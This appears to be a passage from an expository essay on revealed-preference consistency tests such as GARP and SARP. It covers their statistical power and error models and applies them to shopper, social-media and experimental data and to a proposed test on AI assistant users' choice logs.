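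Grouping can also hide contradictions. Suppose that on Friday the assistant offers Omar two direct emails to the landlord, one long and one short, and he picks the long one. On Saturday he sees the same two emails and picks the short one. A researcher who sorts by tone would put both emails in one group and discard both choices, although this is the clearest reversal in the log.

The same difficulty arises when researchers group prompts. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) looks for people who gave conflicting scores to similar prompts in existing collections of ratings. In a collection called PRISM, the typical rater's scores differed by 15 points or more on over half of the similar pairs. In another, PluriHarms, they differed by that much on about a third. One might expect deliberate ratings like these to be steadier than clicks and edits, so the results are discouraging for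 anyone hoping to find stable preferences in a log. How discouraging they are depends on how closely the prompts were matched, because two prompts about the same subject can differ in a detail that would reasonably change the score.

No level of detail is neutral, because broad groups produce cycles that may come from differences the labels ignore, while narrow groups leave nothing to test. A researcher could make a grouping more credible by fixing it before looking at the data, or by reporting the result under several groupings. It would be better to have the assistant write versions that differ in only one respect, but that means running an experiment instead of analyzing an existing log.

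### Tests on shopping and click logs

These problems are milder for online stores, because a store sells the same tent to many people and may show it to one person several times. PrefGraph's *Recommender Systems* explains how to run SARP on such data. The software treats the items a visitor viewed in one session as the menu and the item they bought as the choice. It starts a new session after a 30-minute gap. If a visitor views a tent and a hammock and buys the tent, then views both again a month later and buys the hammock, the software records a violation.

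PrefGraph's developers warn that these menus are reconstructions. People click on things out of curiosity, and a recommendation algorithm determines much of what they see. If the tent had sold out by the second visit, for example, the visitor could look at it but not choose it, and the violation would be an artifact of the reconstructed menu. The developers advise reading the results as descriptions of click patterns, not as evidence that people have inconsistent preferences.

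Useful histories are also scarce. One store's data contain 2.76 million events from 1.4 million visitors, but only about 1,200 of those visitors had at least five usable sessions. Only 47 of the store's visitors qualified for PrefGraph's *Predicting Customer Spend and Engagement*, a benchmark that the developers ran on 11 data sets.

The benchmark shows how hard it is to find data with both known menus and recurring options. Of its eight data sets that consist of menus, only two, from Microsoft News and the Norwegian classifieds site FINN, record the options that the site actually displayed. Those two have repeat rates of 1% and 6%, because news articles and secondhand listings are soon replaced. The grocery service Instacart has the highest repeat rate, 57%, because customers often buy the same products, but the benchmark's developers had to guess the menus. They assumed that customers were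 choosing among the products they had bought from the same aisle in their previous three orders, which leaves out everything else in the aisle.

The developers tested whether consistency scores help a business predict what customers will do. They added 42 measures derived from revealed preference to 13 ordinary ones, such as total spending and how recently the customer had bought something. The added measures clearly improved predictions for one of 32 targets. This suggests that a SARP score computed from a thin log contains little information beyond what simpler statistics provide. However, this is a single benchmark by the software's own developers, and it doesn't test whether the scores measure preferences correctly.

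### Tests on social media

The best-known attempts to test online behavior on a large scale come from the engineer Vikram Krishnamurthy and his co-workers, who use Afriat's inequalities. Each of their social media tests treats a crowd of users as if it were one person, and each needs a substitute for prices.

In *Dynamics of Information Diffusion and Social Sensing*, Krishnamurthy and Hoiles (2018) used 80 days of Twitter data beginning on January 1, 2013. They treated the daily numbers of tweets containing "Microsoft" and "Xbox" as "purchases". The "prices" were the daily number of tweets containing "Sony" and the reciprocal of the number containing "Playstation". The data passed Afriat's test. They constructed a utility function, concluded from it that Twitter users preferred using the word "Microsoft" to using "Xbox", and recommended that marketers concentrate on the Microsoft name.

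They then replaced the Xbox count with its reciprocal, and the data passed again. The data also passed when they used reciprocals for both words. These passes are a serious problem for the interpretation, because the utility functions in Afriat's theorem always rise with each quantity. The original result therefore implies that users prefer more tweets about Xbox, while the result with the Xbox reciprocal implies that they prefer fewer, and they can't prefer both. The passes are also hard to connect to anything a person did. Nobody on Twitter had a fixed budget to divide between the two words, and a tweet about Xbox didn't become more expensive on a day when many people mentioned Sony.

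The choice of variables also mattered in a test on individuals. Twelve students at Princeton bid tokens for questions that would help them prepare for an exam, and Krishnamurthy and Hoiles tested each student's behavior over six auctions. Bidder 4 failed the test when it used the number of bids and the average bid. When the average change in bid replaced the average bid, bidder 11 failed instead. Krishnamurthy and Hoiles acknowledge that the result depends on what the experimenter chooses to measure.

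The same work included one data set with genuine prices, for electricity in ten zones of Ontario over 79 days. Every zone's total consumption failed the consistency test. Totals can fail even if each household is consistent, and the weather changes how much heating people want, so this doesn't prove that Ontarians are inconsistent. Still, it is awkward that the data with real prices failed while the data with invented prices passed in every version.

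### Looking for a change of taste

A failure may mean that preferences changed partway through. Aprem and Krishnamurthy (2016), in *Utility Change Point Detection in Online Social Media*, built a test for this. They assume that a utility function $v$ applies until some unknown date $\tau$, and that from then on each unit of good $i$ is worth an extra $\alpha_i$:

$$u(x,t) = \begin{cases} v(x) & \text{if } t < \tau \\ v(x) + \sum_i \alpha_i x_i & \text{if } t \ge \tau \end{cases}$$

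For each candidate date, the analyst checks whether a modified set of Afriat's inequalities has a solution. This test is stricter than cutting the record in two and testing each part, because the change must take this simple form.

Aprem and Krishnamurthy tried it on Yahoo's Buzz Game, a fantasy stock market from 2005 in which players traded shares in technologies. They used search interest in Wi-Fi and in WiMAX, a rival wireless standard, as the prices, and each day's average share prices as the quantities. The data for April 1 to 29 failed GARP, but the data up to April 17 passed. The model placed the change on April 18, about when Intel announced a WiMAX chip. The smallest adjustment that fitted the data raised only the value of WiMAX.

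The match with the news is encouraging because nothing in the calculation referred to Intel, but it is a single match, made after the fact. Any record that fails must pass up to some date, because one day's data can't fail. Technology companies make announcements often, so that date could fall near one by chance. The quantities were averages over everyone who traded, so the change could have come from new players arriving rather than from anyone changing their mind.

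An example in PrefGraph's documentation shows that random choices can look like a change of taste. It compares the Houtman–Maks index for a user's whole history with the average for its two halves. A user whose ranking switches once averages 1 across the halves and scores 0.616 overall, a gap of 0.384. A user who chooses at random averages 0.717 across the halves and scores 0.342 overall, a gap of 0.375. Random choices score higher in the halves because a shorter record gives them fewer chances to conflict. An analyst would have to look at the scores for the halves, as well as the gap, to tell the two users apart.

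### The YouTube test

The most elaborate of these studies, *Rationally Inattentive Inverse Reinforcement Learning Explains YouTube Commenting Behavior* (Hoiles, Krishnamurthy and Pattanayak, 2019), analyzed about 140,000 videos published between 2007 and 2015. It tested for rational inattention, the theory that attention takes effort, so people decide how much of it each choice deserves. Under this theory, someone can rationally pick a worse option if checking would have taken too long.

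The researchers classed a video as popular if it had more than 10,000 views after one day. They classed the reaction to it, measured a day later, as one of six "actions", each combining few or many comments with negative, neutral or positive sentiment, judged from likes and dislikes. They then tested whether some utility function and some cost of attention could explain the pattern of reactions in each category of video, such as gaming or news.

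Two conditions have to hold. The first is that no action could be improved by swapping it for another, given what the action itself reveals about the situation. If $x$ is the video's popularity, $a$ the action that viewers took and $b$ any alternative, the condition is

$$\sum_x p(x \mid a)\,\bigl[u(x,a) - u(x,b)\bigr] \ge 0$$

Suppose that 80% of heavily commented gaming videos were popular. Suppose also that heavy commenting is worth 1 on a popular video and 0 on an unpopular one, and that light commenting is worth the reverse. On those videos, heavy commenting has an expected value of 0.8 and light commenting 0.2, so the condition holds. If only 30% of them had been popular, light commenting would have had the higher expected value, 0.7 compared with 0.3, and these utilities could not explain why viewers commented heavily.

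The second condition concerns attention. Let $G_{j,k}$ be the expected utility in category $k$ if viewers paid the kind of attention they actually paid in category $j$. For two categories, the condition is

$$G_{1,1} + G_{2,2} \ge G_{2,1} + G_{1,2}$$

Under this condition, viewers can't gain by swapping the attention they give to two categories. The cost of attention drops out because the swap doesn't change the total cost. Suppose a correct judgment is worth 10 on news and 1 on gaming, and viewers are right 60% of the time about news and 90% about gaming. Their total is $6 + 0.9 = 6.9$. Swapping the attention would give $9 + 0.6 = 9.6$, so the condition fails for these utilities. With more categories, the same rule applies to longer chains of swaps, and Hoiles and colleagues compare it to GARP.

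However, the analyst doesn't know what a correct judgment is worth, so in this example they could satisfy the condition by assuming that gaming matters more than news. Data fail the test only if no admissible utilities satisfy both conditions. As with GARP, a useful test also has to exclude indifference between all outcomes.

Ten of the 18 categories passed, and they contained 90% of the videos. Hoiles and colleagues report that the other eight failed by small margins. The result depends heavily on the assumed cost of attention. When they required the cost to follow a standard formula from information theory, only two categories passed. When they tested only the condition on actions, without the one on attention, all 18 passed.

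The study's abstract emphasizes how well the model predicts behavior, and the text gives an accuracy of 83%. The researchers estimated utilities from 80% of the videos and used them to predict the typical reaction to the remaining 20%. They made 18 predictions, one each for popular and unpopular videos in nine categories. They numbered the six actions from 1 to 6 and counted a prediction as accurate if it was within two steps of the right number. Fifteen predictions met that standard, and five of those were exactly right.

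Two steps out of six is a generous margin. According to the study's table of results, someone who always guessed action 4 (many comments, negative sentiment) would have been within two steps in 17 cases, though never exactly right. The numbering is also partly arbitrary, since action 3 means few comments and positive sentiment, the opposite of action 4 in both respects. The predictions therefore add little support to the claim that viewers were maximizing the estimated utilities.

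The passes describe groups of viewers, not individual people. Each observation is a video, and the "agent" is everyone who commented on or rated videos in a given category. A viewer who praised one video in 2009 and never returned is part of the same agent as someone who complained about another in 2014. The study could not detect whether either of them had a consistent ranking.

### The missing test on assistant users

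As of December 2026, no published study appears to have run GARP or SARP on individual users' assistant logs. Researchers who have combined language models with revealed preference tests have mostly tested the models' own choices. Rawat surveys a group of these studies, and Andrews cites one from 2023 that gave GPT-3.5 budgets to spend and found that its choices came close to satisfying the axioms. Such tests avoid every difficulty described here because a researcher can write the menu, set the prices and ask the same model a thousand questions in an afternoon.

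The closest existing design for people is Scale AI's Showdown. Users chat with a model of their choice, and the system occasionally offers them a comparison. If they accept, they see their current model's response next to another model's, without being told which is which, and mark one as better or call both good or both bad. Because Scale AI verifies its users and allows one account each, the log identifies who made each choice. It also contains the complete menu and distinguishes ties from strict preferences, which ordinary choices from a menu don't.

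The comparisons are explicit feedback, so they would test users' judgments and not their everyday behavior. There are also too few per person, since about 60% of participants made three or fewer. The leaderboard in the report has 13 models, which make 78 possible pairs, so three comparisons will seldom cover every pair among three models. And since each response appears only once, a researcher would have to group responses by the model that wrote them. If a user then preferred model A to B, B to C, and C to A, it might mean only that one model is better at code and another at poetry. Scale AI doesn't release the data, so outside researchers can't run the test.

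A proper test would need four things from a log. The easiest for a company to supply is a persistent identifier for each person, although this makes the data more sensitive and harder to share. The log must also record every alternative the user saw, including those they regenerated or scrolled past, and how the screen presented them. Yan and colleagues complain that existing public collections remove this kind of context and treat different products as identical text boxes.

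If a researcher fills in missing comparisons by asking a language model which response the user would have preferred, any cycles could come from the model rather than the user. When *LFQA-HP-1M* used language models as judges, their rates of cyclic preferences ranged from 4.7% for GPT-4o to 15.3% for Gemini 2.5.

The assistant should select which responses to show at least partly at random. If it learns that Omar keeps short replies and stops offering him long ones, he can no longer contradict his earlier choices. The more closely the assistant follows his log, the more consistent the log will look. Random selection would continue to give him chances to choose between short and long replies. It would also prevent hidden patterns, such as Omar seeing bulleted versions only when he asks for plans.

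Finally, some comparisons must recur, which is simplest to arrange by showing people the same pair twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons, and they were more consistent when they had first called one response much better than when they had called it slightly better. Three days is a short time for tastes to change, so much of the inconsistency probably came from pairs they found nearly equal.

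Volunteers will judge the same pair twice, but a user who has already written to the landlord has no reason to choose that email again. Tasks that repeat naturally, such as a weekly status report, are more promising. Each week the assistant could write the report in two of three formats, picked at random, with the same facts and tone, and record which one the user sent. Within a month or two, many users would have compared all three formats in pairs, and a cycle in their choices would be hard to attribute to differences between tasks. The time between comparisons would have to be a compromise, because users may simply remember their last choice after a day, and their preferences have time to change over a month.

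## What tests on shoppers found and how much a pass proves

In the proposed test with weekly status reports, a user could compare each pair of the three formats once in three weeks. If the user flipped a coin every time, eight sets of choices would be equally likely. Only two of them form a cycle, so the user would pass SARP 75% of the time, which gives the test a power of only 25%.

Passing a test with so little power barely distinguishes a user with firm tastes from one with none. Offering every pair a second time would take three more weeks and raise the power to 91%, because a coin flipper could then produce 64 sets of choices and only six of them fit a ranking. But the longer test would also fail more users who do have preferences. The participants who judged pairs of responses twice, three days apart, repeated their choice 68% of the time. At that rate, a user would repeat all three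 format choices only about 31% of the time, and a single reversal fails the test.

### Comparing shoppers with random choosers

In 1987, the economist Stephen Bronars proposed the standard way to estimate the power of a GARP test. A computer simulates shoppers who face the same budgets as the real people and spend the same money at random, then counts how many of them violate GARP.

Ruth, whose two purchases contradicted each other, had $10 to spend on each trip. Apples cost $1 and pears $2 on one trip, and the prices were reversed on the other. At those prices, a shopper with $10 contradicts themselves only by spending more than two-thirds of it on the more expensive fruit on both trips. A shopper who is equally likely to choose any split of the money has a one in three chance of spending that much on each trip and a one in nine chance of doing so on both, so the test has a power of 11%.

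Ruth's choices form a cycle, so they contradict each other even if the test had little power to detect it. Low power does weaken the evidence from a pass, because random choices would often pass too. The apple buyer's two purchases satisfied GARP, but about 91% of random shoppers would also have passed on the same budgets.

Reinhard Selten, another economist, measured a theory's "Area", the share of all possible behavior that the theory allows. For GARP on Ruth's budgets, the Area is eight-ninths, or 0.89. This is also the chance that Bronars's random shopper passes, so the test's power is one minus the Area. Selten scored a theory by subtracting its Area from the share of people whose behavior fits it. Even if every shopper passed on Ruth's budgets, GARP would score only 0.11. Timothy Beatty and Ian Crawford applied the Area to consumer choice in 2011.

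### Why more goods weaken the test

Crawford and Tian (2026) prove in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* that, if the number of purchases stays fixed, the share of possible behavior that satisfies GARP approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of goods grows. Contradictions therefore become a vanishing share of possible behavior, although one might expect more of them from people who choose among hundreds of goods than from people who choose between two.

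To see why, suppose Ruth's shop sells 20 kinds of fruit. On the first trip, ten cost $1 and ten cost $2, and on the second, the two groups swap prices. As before, a shopper violates GARP only by spending more than two-thirds of the money on the expensive group both times. Someone who divides $10 at random among 20 fruits will usually spend about half on each group, just as 20 coin flips usually give about ten heads. The chance of spending more than two-thirds on the expensive group falls from 33% to about 6% per trip, so the chance of a violation falls from 11% to 0.4%.

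The general proof follows the same reasoning. In the fruit example, a basket that divides the money evenly among all the fruits would cost $12.50 at the other trip's prices. The shopper could not have afforded it then, so there is no revealed preference and no cycle. Crawford and Tian show that every possible cycle, of any length, has at least one step where an evenly divided basket would have been too expensive. A shopper can complete the cycle only by tilting the basket heavily toward goods that were relatively cheap at the other prices, and such lopsided baskets are a tiny fraction of the possibilities when there are many goods. If $A_K$ is the Area with $K$ goods, then

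$$A_K \ge 1 - C_T \, e^{-cK}$$

Here $C_T$ is the number of possible cycles among $T$ purchases, and $c$ is a positive number that depends on the prices. The theorem assumes that relative prices stay within fixed limits and continue to differ across goods as the number of goods grows.

For ten purchases, $C_T$ is about 1.1 million, so the formula guarantees nothing until there are a great many goods. But the problem started with far fewer goods in Crawford and Tian's simulations, which used prices that varied about as much as those in grocery records from Denver. With ten purchases, random shoppers passed more than 90% of the time once there were nine goods, and more than 95% with 11. Even with 50 purchases, the pass rate reached 95% by 20 goods.

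Choosing budgets to make contradictions more likely doesn't reliably solve the problem either. Some experimenters set each new budget so that the person can just afford the previous basket. In simulations with ten goods, random shoppers passed 97% of the time under this method, compared with 77% when prices were drawn at random. An extreme price can make the next budget so much larger or smaller that the two hardly overlap.

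A stronger assumption about preferences can restore much of the test's power. With 24 goods and ten purchases, 99.96% of random behavior satisfies GARP. The analyst can also assume that preferences separate into groups, so that a person ranks baskets of fruit the same way however much meat they buy. At most 7% of random behavior then passes with six groups of four goods, and at most 73% with three groups of eight. But a failure becomes harder to interpret, because the person may be inconsistent or may just want different fruit with different meat.

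The theorem is about budgets, so it doesn't apply directly to menus of responses, but recording many attributes causes a similar problem there. If a researcher records ten yes-or-no attributes of each response, such as whether it has bullet points or a caveat, there are 1,024 types of response and more than half a million pairs. A user who sees 50 random pairs and chooses by coin flip will pass SARP about 99.9% of the time, because the comparisons hardly ever form a loop in which choices could contradict each other. With five attributes there are only 32 types and 496 pairs, and the same user would usually fail.

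Here, separability would mean that a user ranks tones the same way whatever the format, so the researcher could test tone by itself. Sorting Omar's three choices by tone alone relies on this assumption, which could easily be false. For example, someone may like blunt emails but gentle feedback on a poem.

### What grocery records show

Supermarket purchases test consistency more strictly than surveys of household spending do. In survey data, incomes usually vary much more than prices, so when two budgets are compared, one often contains the other entirely, and the choices made from them can't contradict each other. Grocery prices change often while a household's food spending stays fairly steady, so the budgets cross and contradictions are possible.

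Echenique and colleagues studied purchases by 494 households at four stores in a Midwestern American city from June 1991 to June 1993. They combined different sizes of the same brand and added up purchases over four-week periods, which gave 26 observations per household. At least 396 of the households violated GARP. For all but one of those 396, purchases from just two periods were enough to show the violation.

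Most violations were small. On average, the trader in the money pump story could have extracted about 6% of a household's food spending, or $12.80 in a month when it spent $213. After allowing for errors in the recorded prices, Echenique and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that the households were rational.

They also ran Bronars's test on the same budgets. Only three or four of the 494 random shoppers violated GARP, compared with 396 of the real ones, so, taken literally, real households were about a hundred times more likely to make inconsistent choices.

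This is because Bronars's random shopper buys a little of everything, and real households don't. In the shop with 20 fruits, someone who divides the money at random among all of them violates GARP 0.4% of the time. Someone who picks one fruit at random on each trip and spends all $10 on it violates GARP 25% of the time, since each pick has an even chance of coming from the expensive group. The 25% would be the same with 200 fruits. Crawford and Tian's theorem therefore depends on what "random" means. It treats every division of the budget as equally likely, so it gives little weight to the lopsided baskets that real people buy.

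Dean and Martin ran into the same difficulty in their 2011 working paper, which covers 977 Denver households over 24 months. When they sorted purchases into 38 categories, random shoppers looked more consistent than real ones. The average household bought from only 8.2 of those categories in a month. When Dean and Martin instead drew the random shoppers' spending patterns from real households' baskets, the real households looked more consistent.

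The main analysis used just three categories: beverages, meals and snacks. Only about 10% of random shoppers passed this test, so it had plenty of power. Among real households, 31% passed. Removing every contradiction would have meant discarding revealed preferences worth 0.16% of spending for the average household and 2.68% for the worst, but even random shoppers averaged only 0.45%. The typical household was more consistent than 73% of the random shoppers who faced its budgets, which is better than chance but not by a wide margin.

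Dean and Martin also found that households with more than one head were more consistent than those with one. This is mildly reassuring for a researcher who worries that couples sharing an assistant account will have conflicting preferences. However, couples often agree on a shopping list, and they have less reason to agree on how an assistant should write to each of them.

### The same people in a store and an experiment

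Experimenters can avoid many of these problems by setting the budgets themselves. In a well-known 2014 study, Syngjoo Choi, Shachar Kariv, Wieland Müller and Dan Silverman had people divide money between two accounts, one of which would pay out. The researchers drew the budgets at random but discarded any that allowed only small amounts of both. Participants had an average CCEI of 0.881. The researchers treated this score as a measure of how well people make decisions and suggested that it could help explain differences in wealth.

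If consistency is a general ability, people who score well in such an experiment should also make consistent choices when they shop. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* with customers of a supermarket chain in southern China. They identified 6,144 customers who had bought both meat and vegetables in every month of 2019 and 2020, and 1,055 of them agreed to take part in an experiment at a nearby store.

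For the shopping test, the researchers calculated how many kilos of meat and vegetables each customer bought each month, and the average shelf price per kilo of what they bought. In the experiment, each person decided 22 times how to divide 100 tokens between two accounts. A token was worth a different amount of cash in each account, and each account had a 50% chance of being the one that paid. A cautious person who divided the tokens fairly evenly could be perfectly consistent, and so could a gambler who put them all where they were worth most.

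| | Supermarket | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Choices per person | 24 months of purchases | 22 decisions |
| People with no GARP violations | 15.5% | 28.2% |
| Average CCEI | 0.946 | 0.941 |
| Average CCEI for random choices | 0.847 | 0.635 |
| Approximate maximizers in the permutation test | 22.65% | 77.06% |

The average CCEIs are almost identical, but the experiment's average is stronger evidence of consistent choice. Random choices scored 0.635 on the experiment's budgets and 0.847 at the supermarket, so a score of 0.941 is much further above chance in the experiment.

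### The permutation test

The last row of the table comes from a test by the economist Laurens Cherchye and others. It compares a person's choices with a shuffled version of them. The computer keeps each budget in place but shuffles the person's spending proportions. This is a more demanding comparison than one with a random shopper who has no habits.

Ruth spent 20% of her money on apples on the first trip and 80% on the second, so the only possible shuffle is to swap these shares. After the swap, she buys eight apples and one pear when apples are cheap, then one apple and eight pears when pears are cheap. These purchases satisfy GARP and have a CCEI of 1, compared with 0.8 for her real purchases. Her spending was therefore less consistent when matched with the prices she actually faced than when shuffled.

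Chen and colleagues shuffled each person's choices up to 10,000 times. They counted someone as an approximate utility maximizer if fewer than 5% of the shuffled versions had a higher CCEI than the real one. About 5% of people would meet this standard by luck. In the supermarket, 22.65% met it, which is well above chance but far below the 77.06% in the experiment. With a stricter cutoff of 1%, the figures were 5.21% and 67.87%.

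Some of the other 77% of supermarket customers may have had consistent preferences rather than shopping at random. The test detects people whose spending responds to prices in a consistent way, and some consistent preferences call for no such response. For example, a customer might spend about 60% of her food money on meat every month, whatever the prices. Spending a constant proportion satisfies GARP perfectly, and small deviations would hardly lower her CCEI. But shuffling her months would hardly change it either, so the test would probably not count her as a maximizer.

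### Does consistency carry over?

People who were more consistent in the experiment were not more consistent in the supermarket. The rank correlation between CCEIs in the two settings was −0.011, and for the other three indices it ranged from −0.007 to 0.050. Under the permutation test, 22.5% of those who counted as maximizers in the experiment also did in the supermarket, compared with 23.1% of the rest.

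One possible reason is that gambling and grocery shopping require different kinds of judgment. To check this, Chen and colleagues gave another 302 customers three tasks, which involved choosing gambles, sharing money with a stranger, and buying ham and tomatoes. Scores on the three tasks correlated at between 0.25 and 0.41, so consistency did carry over when the topic changed but the format stayed much the same. The most direct check would have been to compare choices in the grocery task with real purchases, but these customers had not shopped often enough for that.

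Even within the supermarket, customers' consistency in some categories or years was a poor predictor of their consistency in others. Among 822 customers who bought meat, vegetables, fruit and snacks every month, the researchers correlated each customer's score for two of the categories with their score for the other two. The three possible pairings gave correlations of 0.173, 0.096 and −0.046. For 938 customers with four years of records, the correlations between scores from two of the years and scores from the other two were between 0.112 and 0.186. A score that barely predicts the same person's supermarket score in other years could hardly predict their behavior in an experiment, so the near-zero correlation between store and experiment may partly reflect an unreliable score.

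The researchers' price calculations could have added noise, because a customer who switched from pork to beef would appear to face a higher price for meat. But the correlations changed little when the researchers used only pork and leafy vegetables, or assigned every customer the same monthly prices in the analysis.

All these correlations are between consistency scores, so the low correlations don't show that anyone's tastes changed. A customer could favor meat in 2018 and 2019, favor vegetables in 2020 and 2021, and have a perfect CCEI in both periods. Another could have the same tastes throughout but score lower in one period because they shopped carelessly.

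Scores for combined years give better evidence about preferences, because a change in taste can create contradictions between the years. The 938 customers had an average CCEI of 0.966 for 2018 and 2019 together, and 0.959 for 2018 and 2021 together. On average, then, a single utility function for each customer fitted purchases three years apart almost as well as purchases from neighboring years. However, the budgets in the second pair were a slightly easier test, with random choices scoring 0.871 instead of 0.852, so some drift in tastes could have gone undetected.

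Chen and colleagues looked for smaller shifts by splitting each customer's record by season. They calculated how far the CCEI for two seasons combined fell below the lower of the two separate scores. Longer records fail more easily, so they compared this drop with the drop for random splits of the same size. The drop was 0.012 for spring and fall and 0.009 for random splits. Spring and winter also differed more than chance would explain, and customers seemed to favor vegetables in spring. Discounted and full-price purchases differed similarly, as did purchases at mealtimes and at other times. All these differences were statistically detectable but very small.

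Echenique and colleagues found no such pattern when they compared ice cream with all other food. The average money pump was 1.52% between summer and winter, lower than the 2.16% between winter and spring, even though tastes for ice cream probably differ most between summer and winter. They point out that stores often lower prices when demand peaks, which could hide a seasonal change of taste, just as cheaper pears could hide a change in the apple buyer's taste.

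### Are the violations cheap or the tests weak?

Most shoppers violate GARP, but the average violation is small by every index. This may mean that people have stable preferences and make minor mistakes, or that the budgets could not have exposed larger inconsistencies.

Suppose apples cost $1.00 a kilo and pears $1.10, and the next month the prices swap. A shopper with $11 to spend each month buys only pears in the first month and only apples in the second. The other basket would have cost $10 each time, so the CCEI is 0.91, the lowest score possible on these budgets. The shopper's preference may have switched completely from pears to apples, yet by this index only 9% of the budget was wasted.

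This weakens an argument that Echenique and colleagues make for stable preferences. They reason that a change of taste would produce a large money pump, so the small ones in their data suggest that tastes stayed the same. But when someone with prices $p$ and basket $x$ changes tastes, and then buys basket $x'$ at prices $p'$, the trader's profit from a contradiction is

$$(p' - p) \cdot (x' - x)$$

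The profit from a money pump depends on how much prices change as well as how much the basket changes. If prices barely move, even a complete change of taste produces only a small profit.

Comparing real shoppers with random ones helps separate the two readings, because both face the same limits. In Chen and colleagues' supermarket data, real customers fell 0.054 short of a perfect CCEI and random ones 0.153, so real customers wasted about 35% as much. In Dean and Martin's data, removing contradictions cost 0.16% of spending for real households and 0.45% for random ones, a ratio that is also about 35%. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the real participants' CCEI shortfall was about 16% of the random choosers'.

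The experiment therefore supports the first reading fairly well, because random choices led to large mistakes and most people avoided them. In the supermarkets, violations cost shoppers less than random choices would have, but much of the reason they seemed to cost so little was the budgets. Cherchye's test also could not distinguish most customers' purchases from a shuffled version of them. It is reasonable to say that grocery shoppers are somewhat consistent, but much less reasonable to say that their inconsistencies never cost them much.

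Even the experiment gives only limited support for stable preferences. Participants became more consistent with practice, and their average CCEI rose from 0.967 in the first half of the decisions to 0.981 in the second. Some also seemed to follow simple rules. About a quarter of the participants in the second experiment consistently picked options near the middle when the two accounts had similar exchange rates. Those who did so when gambling were more than twice as likely to do so when sharing money with a stranger. These choices are compatible with a utility function, but Chen and colleagues suspect that the similar screens prompted a similar shortcut. If so, a consistent record might reflect how a person handles a particular screen, and a different screen might produce a different consistent record.

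## Random error, pooled users and the reward a model learns

Suppose a user has a stable ranking of three report formats but sends the wrong one 10% of the time. In the six-week version of the status report test, which offers every pair twice, this user would fail SARP about 46% of the time. So a failure may mean that the user has no stable ranking, or only that they sometimes click the wrong button.

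Econometricians tell these apart by modeling the error and checking whether it could account for the failures. Some models keep the person's ranking fixed and assume the record of choices contains mistakes. Others let the ranking vary from one choice to the next.

### Mistakes in the record

Researchers often handle mistakes by finding the smallest change that would make the data pass a consistency test, then deciding whether that change is small enough to accept. Aguiar and Kashaev (2017), in *Stochastic Revealed Preferences with Measurement Error*, object that any data will pass if changed enough. Because researchers set the cutoff by judgment, nobody knows how often this method wrongly rejects consistent people.

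People answering household surveys often misremember what they spent on particular things, but a comparison with official records in Denmark found that the average total spending they reported was about right. Aguiar and Kashaev's own test therefore assumes that errors in total spending average out to zero. It checks whether any errors with this property could have turned perfectly consistent purchases into the ones the survey recorded. If none could, the test rejects consistency.

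They applied the test to a Spanish survey of 185 single people and 2,004 couples, which recorded spending on 17 categories over four quarters. The hypothesis was that people discount the future at a constant rate (exponential discounting) and so stick to their plans as time passes. This hypothesis is stricter than GARP because it covers when people spend as well as what they buy.

A deterministic test, which treats every recorded figure as exact, rejected exponential discounting for 84.3% of the single people and 89.8% of the couples in the survey. The same test also rejected it in 79.4% of cases in a simulation where every household did discount exponentially and only the records contained errors. Recording errors could therefore explain most of the rejections in the real survey.

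After allowing for error, Aguiar and Kashaev found that exponential discounting was compatible with the data from single people but not with the data from couples. Their explanation is that two people can each stick to their plans while their household does not, if one is more patient than the other. A model that treats a couple as two people with separate preferences did fit the couples' data.

The two groups' results may differ partly because of the groups' sizes. In simulations with 2,000 households, the test detected departures from exponential discounting at least 72% of the time. It would have less power with only 185, so the fact that the single people passed is weaker evidence.

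Aguiar and Kashaev also reanalyzed an experiment in which 154 people each made 50 decisions about dividing money among three accounts. Only 13% satisfied GARP. The data were compatible with everyone being consistent if participants misread the prices on the screen but were right on average, but not if they read the prices correctly and misclicked. Aguiar and Kashaev conclude that misreading was probably the main source of error.

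The same choices can therefore pass or fail depending on which mistakes the analyst allows, so they need separate evidence about mistakes. In this case, some evidence came from another experiment with a similar screen, where participants tried to click on a marked target and their misses averaged out to about zero. Assistant logs don't come with such a check, but a company could create one by occasionally offering two versions of a response that differ only in an obvious typo and counting how often users keep the one with the typo.

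### Rankings that vary

A user may reverse an earlier choice without making a mistake, perhaps because they want short answers on busy days and long ones on quiet days. In a random utility model, the user always picks the option that ranks highest, but the ranking is drawn at random from a fixed distribution for each choice. The same mathematics describes a group of people who each have one fixed ranking, with each choice in the log made by a different person.

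Suppose an anonymous log shows that users keep a short answer over a long one 70% of the time. It could be that everyone prefers short answers but chooses wrongly 30% of the time, that 70% of users always prefer short answers and the rest always prefer long ones, or that every user prefers short answers on 70% of days. This is a failure of identification, because even a longer log would still show 70% and we couldn't tell which explanation is right.

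Following individual users would help show whether the crowd is split. If it is, each person makes the same choice every time. If the variation comes from slips or changes of mood instead, a person offered the same pair twice makes the same choice only 58% of the time ($0.7^2 + 0.3^2$). The log still wouldn't distinguish slips from changes of mood.

Even a model this flexible can't explain all data. Suppose users choose a short email over a long one 60% of the time, and over a bulleted one 60% of the time. If they then see all three, the model implies that they will choose the short one between 20% and 60% of the time. They can't choose it more often than that because any ranking that puts it first also puts it above the long one. The minimum is 20% because at most 40% of rankings put the long email above it and at most 40% put the bulleted one above it, so at least 20% put it first.

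H. D. Block and Jacob Marschak derived conditions of this kind in 1960. If $P(s \mid M)$ is the share of choices that go to the short email when the menu is $M$, and $l$ and $b$ are the long and bulleted emails, the lower limit comes from

$$1 - P(s \mid \{s,l\}) - P(s \mid \{s,b\}) + P(s \mid \{s,l,b\}) \ge 0$$

The left side is the share of rankings that put the short email last, which can't be negative.

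Checking all the Block–Marschak conditions requires data on choices from every possible menu. Daniel McFadden and Marcel Richter later found a condition that works with any collection of menus. For any list of choices from those menus, if we add up the share of the time people make each choice when offered its menu, the total can't exceed the largest number of choices on the list that are consistent with a single ranking.

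A consistent ranking can produce at most two of the choices A over B, B over C, and C over A. In any mixture of such rankings, the shares of the three choices can therefore total at most 200%. If people make each choice 70% of the time, the total is 210%, so no mixture of consistent rankings could produce those shares in the long run. This holds whether the mixture describes one person's changing moods or differences among people in a crowd.

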